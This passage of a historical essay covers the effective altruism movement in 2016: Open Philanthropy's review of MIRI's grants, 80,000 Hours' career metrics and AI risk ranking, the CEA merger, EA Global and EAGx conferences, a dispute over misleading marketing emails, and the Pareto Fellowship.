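The smallest of the four grants, $500,000 to MIRI, took an unusual amount of work to evaluate. Mainstream academics seldom studied the problems MIRI worked on, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its research. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent the papers to four technical advisers: Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the staff and advisers then met for a whole day to discuss it.

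The five results belonged to a programme called Agent Foundations. Four dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, a person might reasonably be 10% confident that some enormous number is prime, although the answer is already fixed. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

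Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on a computer system for checking proofs. The staff summed up the advisers' view by comparing all five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had persuaded Karnofsky to make AI such a high priority.

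Open Philanthropy therefore decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for making a smaller grant:

- Its own assessment could be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI.
- MIRI had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving an AI the right values, at a time when hardly anyone else was interested.
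- The grant might bring more people, and a wider range of approaches, into a very small field.
- MIRI was starting a second programme, closer to mainstream machine learning, which the reviewers had not assessed.
- Its senior staff had spent a great deal of time helping with the review.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could have defended granting MIRI anything from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signalled their attitude. They also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. If so, MIRI had to some extent set back the field that Open Philanthropy was trying to build.

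In its reply to the reviews, MIRI (2016) called them "generally negative" and their criticisms reasonable, but disagreed about how much the work mattered. Two of the papers that reviewers had thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, a stronger result that MIRI had not yet published. MIRI argued that if reviewers could not foresee this, either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

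Before the review, MIRI also predicted that outsiders would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews are only weak evidence against the research, but a funder also has few ways to find out if the research is going badly.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the rate it had refused earlier. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in safety. Open Philanthropy had looked for such a person before without success. A funder that keeps consulting experts will eventually find a supporter for almost any project, so one good review should not count for much against a larger number of poor ones.

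Open Philanthropy remained sceptical after considering its advisers' opinions together. It concluded only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is enough for a funder that practises hits-based giving. That conclusion is harder to reconcile with a talk Dewey gave that year. He said a major test for any grant was whether it would be useful if AI matched human abilities within about 20 years, and by the advisers' account, Agent Foundations was unlikely to pass that test.

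### How 80,000 Hours counted careers

AI safety was short of people as well as money. 80,000 Hours, which ran separately from the newly merged CEA, had decided in 2015 that the field lacked technical researchers. It tried to supply them, and measured its success in "significant plan changes".

80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* counts a change when someone reports in a survey that 80,000 Hours caused them to change their intended career path, and that they believe the change will increase the good they do over their lifetime. A mathematician who moved into economics would count, as would a banker who kept their job but gave away an extra 10% of their income. Someone who came to think that AI was the most pressing problem but changed nothing else would not count.

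From October 2015 staff also scored each change by how much extra good they expected from it. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* has typical examples:

- 10: someone who went to work at an organisation like GiveWell, or began giving it and its like more than $100,000 a year.
- 1: someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge, or began a quantitative degree in order to work on a pressing problem.
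- 0.1: someone who set out to gain useful skills but was less obviously focused on a pressing problem.

One person rated 10 therefore added as much to the total as a hundred people rated 0.1. In 2016 about 1,400 people reported changes, and their scores added up to a little over 900. The total had almost tripled in a year. Staff acknowledged that some of the growth came from surveying more users, which uncovered changes they would previously have missed.

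The bigger weakness is that 80,000 Hours scored its own work, and any error in the scores carries over into the total. When assessing whether it had justified its costs, 80,000 Hours called its estimates "very uncertain", because it is hard to know what people would have done without the charity.

### The would-be AI safety researchers

80,000 Hours' *Annual review Dec 2016* (2016) reports that the charity's 2015 guide to a career in AI safety research had received over 8,000 views. It also reports that staff had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risks, wanted to do AI safety research and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Staff found a machine learning researcher to advise the group.

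Wiblin, in a version of 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk, put the number of people working directly on the problem at fewer than 100 worldwide. If all 46 had succeeded, they could have increased that number by half or more. By December 2016, the review credited the group with two jobs, one at a leading company working on general AI and one at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

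Frances Ding is one example of a plan change. She was studying biology and computer science at Harvard and mostly expected to go to medical school. After meeting effective altruists at a student event in 2014, she came to believe that AI was a real problem but did not see how she could help. 80,000 Hours' articles, along with a workshop and coaching in April 2016, persuaded her that she could help. She reasoned that as a doctor she would be one of many with almost identical training, whereas few people worked on AI safety. By December she had a place on a machine learning course at Cambridge and was waiting to hear about funding.

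80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that Ding would have chosen AI without its help, but accepted that effective altruism might have changed her career in some other way. She credited the charity with a pivotal role. A student group, friends and encouraging professors also played a part, and no survey can measure very precisely how much each contributed.

AI was much less prominent among the changes that 80,000 Hours rated most highly. Of the 32 people it rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, 16 had moved to effective altruist organisations. Four were in categories named for AI: two in safety research, one helping to build the field and one studying machine learning. Five were earning money to give away, and three were very rich donors. The scoring partly explains why so many were at effective altruist organisations, since taking a job at one was itself a typical reason for a 10. Some of those 16 people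 may also have worked on AI, but the categories wouldn't show it.

The charity still produced many donors. It counted 115 people who took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016 because of its work, two and a half times the number of aspiring AI researchers it counted. In a random sample of 30 people rated 1 that year, seven had taken the pledge, two had chosen a PhD in economics or machine learning, and five had chosen policy work on top problems, which might include AI.

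These proportions lag behind the advice. Staff estimated that the most valuable changes take several years, so many of those in 2016 began with conversations in 2014, before the AI guide existed. The following year's results fit that explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports that new changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50, and it lists technical AI safety first among the fields where the charity had mainly placed people.

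### Ranking the world's problems

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk first on its list of problems since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). It published its profile of the problem in April 2016, before Open Philanthropy's announcement in May.

The ranking was the sum of scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability, which closely match Open Philanthropy's three criteria. In Wiblin's version of the profile, AI scored 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The scale score was based on an estimated 1% to 10% chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years.

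The scale was logarithmic, with every two points representing a tenfold difference. On the charity's 2016 assumptions, AI was more than a thousand times as promising an area to work in as health in poor countries. But a thousandfold lead is only six points, so it would have disappeared if staff had overrated AI by two points on each of the three factors. Errors of that size are easy to imagine, because each score was a judgement about something nobody could measure well.

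Open Philanthropy recommended far more money for GiveWell's charities than for AI, so it did not allocate money as if the thousandfold figure were right. Ordinary effective altruists also put poverty far ahead of AI in the movement's 2015 survey, though the respondents were self-selected. They answered before the profile and the May announcement, so the survey is a useful baseline but doesn't show whether members later followed their organisations.

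### The growth since 2016

Both programmes later grew much larger. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Russell's centre with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*. That grant alone was more than the total it had recommended for AI in 2016.

80,000 Hours has since made AI the centre of its strategy. In 2025 it was expanding its advice on how to help the world through the transition to artificial general intelligence. It had also widened its list of AI problems, because its original profile was mainly about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its current career guide, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, at least ten times Wiblin's figure. For many other risks from AI, 80,000 Hours thinks the number is still in the tens.

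## Conferences, the merger at CEA and the Pareto Fellowship

Until July 2016 CEA was a loose federation of five teams. Giving What We Can collected pledges and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. The Global Priorities Project, which CEA ran with the Future of Humanity Institute, worked on policy and on how to compare causes. Effective Altruism Outreach promoted the movement, and a central team handled operations for the others. In July all except 80,000 Hours merged into a single organisation, with MacAskill as chief executive.

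### Why four teams merged

In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) recalled why the founders had wanted to keep the teams apart. In 2011 they worried that 80,000 Hours would be much more controversial than Giving What We Can, because it encouraged some people to earn a lot in order to give it away. They also thought separate organisations could reach different audiences and attract donors who cared about only one project.

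By 2016 these reasons had weakened. The term "effective altruism" had caught on, and outsiders treated CEA as one organisation anyway. Money and staff were easier to find. Two teams were both trying to help local groups grow, which confused the groups and their donors, and any decision that affected everyone had to go through a slow committee of team leaders. MacAskill also had more free time, because the publicity for his book was dying down and Oxford had cut his teaching. 80,000 Hours stayed out because it was already the most independent team and its work did not overlap with the others'. CEA remained its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it provided the project's legal home.

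MacAskill wanted the merged organisation to put more emphasis on "cause neutrality (rather than a focus on global poverty)". A cause-neutral organisation chooses problems by how much good it can do, without favouring any cause in advance. He also wanted "means neutrality", or as much interest in careers, research and policy as in donations. CEA would encourage new local groups to call themselves effective altruism groups instead of Giving What We Can groups. It would replace its own list of poverty charities with GiveWell's, and perhaps point donors to charities in other fields, with a warning that nobody had assessed them as thoroughly.

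The announcement did not mention AI. But CEA had concentrated on poverty, so becoming neutral between causes meant giving poverty less emphasis. It did this within three months of Open Philanthropy making its case for prioritising AI risk.

Giving What We Can fared badly after the merger. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledges in *Mistakes we've made*, a page last updated in January 2024, that it gave the project relatively little staff time from 2016 to 2020, which probably meant fewer pledges and smaller donations. From 2017, the person mainly responsible for the project had another full-time job at CEA. The pledge form was broken for two weeks that year. A 2018 estimate put the loss at 25% to 70% of membership growth, depending on how fast the project would otherwise have grown.

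In 2017 CEA instead said the slowdown happened because it had begun asking people to treat the pledge as a serious lifelong commitment. That may be partly right. Its earlier pledge drives had sometimes led students to sign up without much thought, and losing those pledges does little harm.

CEA was neglecting many things besides Giving What We Can, so the neglect was not necessarily a decision to abandon poverty. It had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, each with somewhat different plans, and its board did not supervise them closely. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and about ten projects that took up significant time. Giving What We Can recovered after it got a full-time head in 2020 and began to operate independently.

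### EA Global in Berkeley

CEA's main conference, EA Global, took place at the University of California, Berkeley, from 5 to 7 August 2016. Its executive producer, Amy Labenz (2016), reported in *Review of EA Global 2016* that it received 2,152 applications and had just over 1,000 attendees, which made it the largest gathering of effective altruists up to then. The budget was $250,000, not counting staff time and travel, and CEA expected to pay about $20,000 of that after ticket sales and sponsorship. Food was the largest expense, at about $100 per person.

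CEA surveyed the attendees twice. Straight after the closing talk, 255 people filled in a short form and gave the conference an average of 6.1 out of 7. A week later, 92 people answered a longer survey. Of these, 14% said the conference had significantly changed their life plans, 27% said it had changed how much they meant to give to effective charities, and 5% said it had led them to take the Giving What We Can pledge.

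About a quarter of the attendees answered the first survey and fewer than a tenth answered the second. Labenz warned that people the conference had influenced were probably more likely to reply, and the pledge count offers a way to check. If 5% of all attendees had taken the pledge, at least 50 people would have signed, but CEA could find only 23 who did so at the conference or in the following weeks. Some of those 23 might have signed anyway. The 14% who reported new life plans amount to about 13 people, and there is no similar count to show how many other attendees changed their plans or whether the 13 carried theirs out.

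### AI on the programme

The 2015 conference at Google's California campus had left many people thinking that effective altruism was mostly about technology and AI. Labenz blamed this largely on Elon Musk. He had only taken part in a side event on AI, but some of the organisers' publicity featured him so prominently that people saw him as the face of the conference. Labenz wrote that the team had never intended to focus on AI.

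The 2015 conference involved more than Musk, however. *EA Global Videos*, a list of its recordings, includes a panel on how to make a difference to existential risk, with speakers from four organisations. Attendees had also complained that earlier conferences concentrated too much on particular causes, so in 2016 the organisers made less effort to attract famous speakers and chose "effective altruism as an intellectual project" as their theme.

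Attendees planned their weekend on the conference's website, EA Global (2016). Their saved schedules list 12 sessions in Zellerbach Hall, which hosted the opening and closing talks. Only one of the 12 was about AI, a Sunday panel at 9 a.m. on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with speakers including Amodei, Dewey and Ord. Other sessions in the hall covered malaria, factory farming, government policy and the failure of many scientific results to replicate. A panel on ending poverty, which Peter Singer opened by video, was held in Pauley Ballroom East.

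The smaller rooms hosted more sessions on AI. Olah presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, MIRI held two sessions on its research, and the Foundational Research Institute held one on focusing AI safety work on preventing suffering. Saved schedules list only what particular people wanted to see, so they don't show AI's share of the whole programme. They do show that people interested in AI safety could find plenty to attend, while those interested in poverty or animals could spend the weekend without hearing much about AI.

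### The marketing dispute

CEA had publicly committed to a large conference before it knew how many people would come. Based on its experience in 2015, it expected about 90% of accepted applicants to claim a ticket, but only 62.5% did, even after heavy late promotion. It sold about 85% of the tickets in the final month.

Many of the complaints were about how CEA had pursued people nominated by others, sending each of them up to three emails. For part of the campaign, the third email arrived under the nominator's name, followed by "via EAG", although the nominator had neither written nor seen it. On the movement's online forum, one attendee called the conference the best weekend in memory but wrote that the dishonest marketing had damaged their trust in CEA's staff. Some of the friends this attendee had nominated now associated effective altruism with deception.

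CEA's director of marketing replied that the email address and the text made the real sender clear, and that milder wording would have meant fewer attendees. He asked the critics whether they would still avoid off-putting language if it brought in 100 more people, each worth $4,200 in donations to effective charities, for a total of $420,000.

Two people answered with estimates of their own:

- One guessed that the movement's brand was worth about $1 billion and that the emails might cost 0.1% of it, or $1 million. He added that he did not really believe in the method and only wanted to show how such a comparison might begin.
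- The attendee who had complained first valued a year of CEA's work at about $154 million, by scaling up from the expected value of new pledges. If people who now distrusted CEA took their help elsewhere, the loss of efficiency might waste about 0.42% of that, or $638,849.

Both figures are higher than $420,000, but all three rest on guesses. If the damage to the brand were 0.04% instead of 0.1%, it would cost $400,000, and the benefit of the emails would slightly exceed the cost. Another commenter objected to making this trade, and thought candour should give way to effectiveness only in very exceptional circumstances. That seems the better policy for a movement that asks people to trust its advice about where to send their money, because an organiser who wants to fill a hall can easily underestimate the cost of lost trust, which is hard to measure.

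The marketing director accepted that the emails had been a mistake. The critic withdrew a general charge that CEA had invented deadlines, after learning that some of them had a practical purpose. CEA later judged itself more harshly than the critic had. It now counts "fake deadlines" and emails "from" people who had not checked the content among the messages it considers dishonest, and notes that the staff involved have left.

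### The first EAGx events

In 2016 CEA also began to support EAGx conferences, which local groups organised. The first two took place in Boston and Berkeley on 30 April. By August there had been four, and in the opening keynote MacAskill announced seven more, including one in Nairobi the following week.

Almost 200 people came to EAGxBoston, which cost about $3,900. The organisers invited speakers on a wide range of causes and had trouble finding only one, a climate change speaker for a panel on global catastrophic risks. They learned their budget less than two weeks before the event, so they bought much of the food from grocery shops and did not record the talks.

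EAGxBerkeley was a one-day student event, separate from the much larger EA Global held on the same campus in August. It had around 80 attendees and cost $2,721. Two of the organisers, Shah and Cotra, published an unusually frank account of its results. In a survey afterwards, 17% of respondents said they would now consider effectiveness when donating, which they had not done before, and 7% said a session had led them to change their career plans. The organisers were unimpressed because, in their experience, very few such changes actually happen.

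They judged that four to six more Giving What We Can pledges would have done more good than the whole conference. Counting four pledges at $60,000 each, they valued its benefits at $240,000, which is still a lot for under $3,000 and about 500 hours of work by organisers and speakers. But over the same term, their student club's ordinary activities had produced nine or ten pledges that they thought would almost certainly not have happened otherwise. They concluded that the club did about five times as much good as the conference and was two to three times as cost-effective.

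Shah and Cotra also found CEA's outreach team hard to work with. Organisers asked three times for a grant application, and the team missed its own deadline each time. The Berkeley students gave up and used $1,905 of their club's money. A member of the outreach team replied that the team had asked too much of one part-time employee, who was also a student, and should not have launched two conferences at once. CEA lists slow or absent communication with EAGx organisers among its mistakes from 2016 to 2019.

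Oxford held an EAGx conference later in 2016. One visitor from Geneva expected little beyond good company, but was impressed by workshops on planning and disagreement and by talks on extreme events and using data to fight poverty. The visitor missed all the AI sessions, and noticed that many people were discussing policy work as a possible top priority. The event is easy to confuse with EA Global Oxford, which took place a year earlier. Giving What We Can's *EA Global Oxford* (2015) describes that conference as the third in a series, after Melbourne and California. *EAGxOxford 2026* announced another EAGx conference in Oxford, planned for 25 to 27 September 2026.

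### The Pareto Fellowship

The Pareto Fellowship was a summer programme in the San Francisco Bay Area for promising students and people early in their careers. CEA sponsored it, and two of CEA's American staff ran it. It offered training, free room and board, help with starting projects and introductions to useful people. Nearly 500 people applied and about 20 took part, most of them of undergraduate age. The fellows lived together for about three months, first attending workshops and then working on projects with a mentor.

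The house belonged to Leverage Research, which had started the conference series that EA Global grew out of. Leverage and its sister organisation, Paradigm Academy, also provided much of the training. CEA had not made their role clear to applicants. One former fellow later wrote that some participants, perhaps most, learned of Leverage's involvement only when they arrived and found out where they would be living. The two groups' ties to effective altruism were not generally secret, and the EA Global schedule lists open office hours for both at the August conference.

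The same fellow thought the programme had included a good deal of psychological and social experimentation without participants' informed consent. Several fellows went on to work for Leverage, and the summer had felt partly like a recruiting drive. Even so, this fellow believed most participants had found the programme very useful in some ways, and strange and possibly harmful in others. Participants generally rated Leverage's sessions well on feedback forms, though they may have hesitated to complain because they were living in their teachers' house.

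Two applicants said their interviews had disturbed them. The interviewers had taught them a technique for reporting their beliefs and asked them to try it during the call. One applicant also had to talk at length, without preparation, about what they instinctively expected to happen to humanity, and felt humiliated afterwards. The other pointed out that the exercise demanded a lot of trust from people trying to make a good professional impression. These are only two accounts out of several hundred interviews, but they agree closely, and CEA has since acknowledged reports that the interviews were unprofessional and made some applicants deeply uncomfortable.

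CEA also disclosed that a staff member leading the programme had appeared to plan a romantic relationship with a fellow during the programme. It called this unwise because of the power difference, and said it knew of no resulting harm and no breach of its formal policy. CEA's leaders had not been watching their American staff closely and later said they should have stepped in sooner.

CEA ended the fellowship in December 2016 for a different reason. It counted 14 or 15 significant plan changes among 18 fellows, but judged them too small to justify the cost per person. It called the programme a valuable experiment and promised a detailed review, which it never published. CEA now thinks that making the promise and breaking it were both mistakes, and that a review would no longer be worth the time. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what the fellows changed their plans to, or whether any went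 into AI safety. The fellowship is therefore much better evidence of how poorly CEA supervised its projects than of which causes it favoured.

### A turn or a disclosure

CEA spoke for a movement whose members disagreed about causes, and it has admitted that it sometimes presented its own preferences as theirs. In its earliest example, EA Global lacked strong sessions on animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016, and some people who worked on it felt unvalued. The 2015 conference also served factory-farmed meat.

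At EA Global in 2016, the menu was vegetarian and vegan, a panel in the main hall discussed factory farming, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for poverty charities, was scheduled to run a research workshop. CEA explained that none of the organisers worked in animal advocacy and that they had not taken enough advice from people who did. This is believable, and it would account for the weak animal sessions even if the organisers had no wish to promote the long-run future. In 2017 CEA hired a consultant to improve the animal sessions.

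The Leaders Forum is better evidence of a bias toward the long run. CEA started this private meeting in 2016 for central figures in the movement to discuss strategy. Over time it invited more people from organisations that worked on global catastrophic risks or had a longtermist outlook, until the attendees no longer represented the movement's leaders. CEA kept the name until 2019 and later changed it to "Coordination Forum".

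Most of the other examples also date from after 2016. The 2018 edition of CEA's *Effective Altruism Handbook* gave far more attention to AI than to any other cause. From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty, which was still the most popular cause among respondents to the movement's survey.

These dates suggest that CEA changed gradually and that 2016 was near the beginning of the change. Some scholars argue instead that the movement's leaders were concerned with the long-run future from the start and became more open about it in these years.

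Ord's history gives this argument some support. He was already worried about existential risk when he met MacAskill in 2009. In the keynote he traced the idea to the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, by his doctoral supervisor Derek Parfit. Parfit thought humanity's survival might be among the most important moral issues because human history could be just beginning. CEA was also working with the Future of Humanity Institute before the merger.

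But Ord's interest in poverty was real, not a cover for this concern. By his own account, writing an essay on global poverty as a student in 2005 led him to promise to give away most of his future income, and the first charity that Giving What We Can recommended treated people for parasitic worms. MacAskill, who took charge of CEA in 2016, thought Ord's worry about existential risk was absurd when he first heard it and only later came to share it. "Disclosure" may be a fair word for what Ord did, but it doesn't describe MacAskill's change of mind.

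The charge of concealment is stronger for the years after the merger. In December 2019 CEA's executive director conceded that the organisation had promoted longtermism in somewhat underhand ways, and that people had reason to be suspicious of how it ranked causes. He wanted CEA to teach principles where possible. When it had to divide space between causes, as at a conference or in a handbook, he thought it should follow the range of expert opinion, which he guessed would give 70% to 80% to existential risk and other longtermist work. He later lowered the figure to about 60%. Both figures depend on whom CEA counts as an expert, and many specialists in comparing causes worked for organisations that already put the long-run future first.
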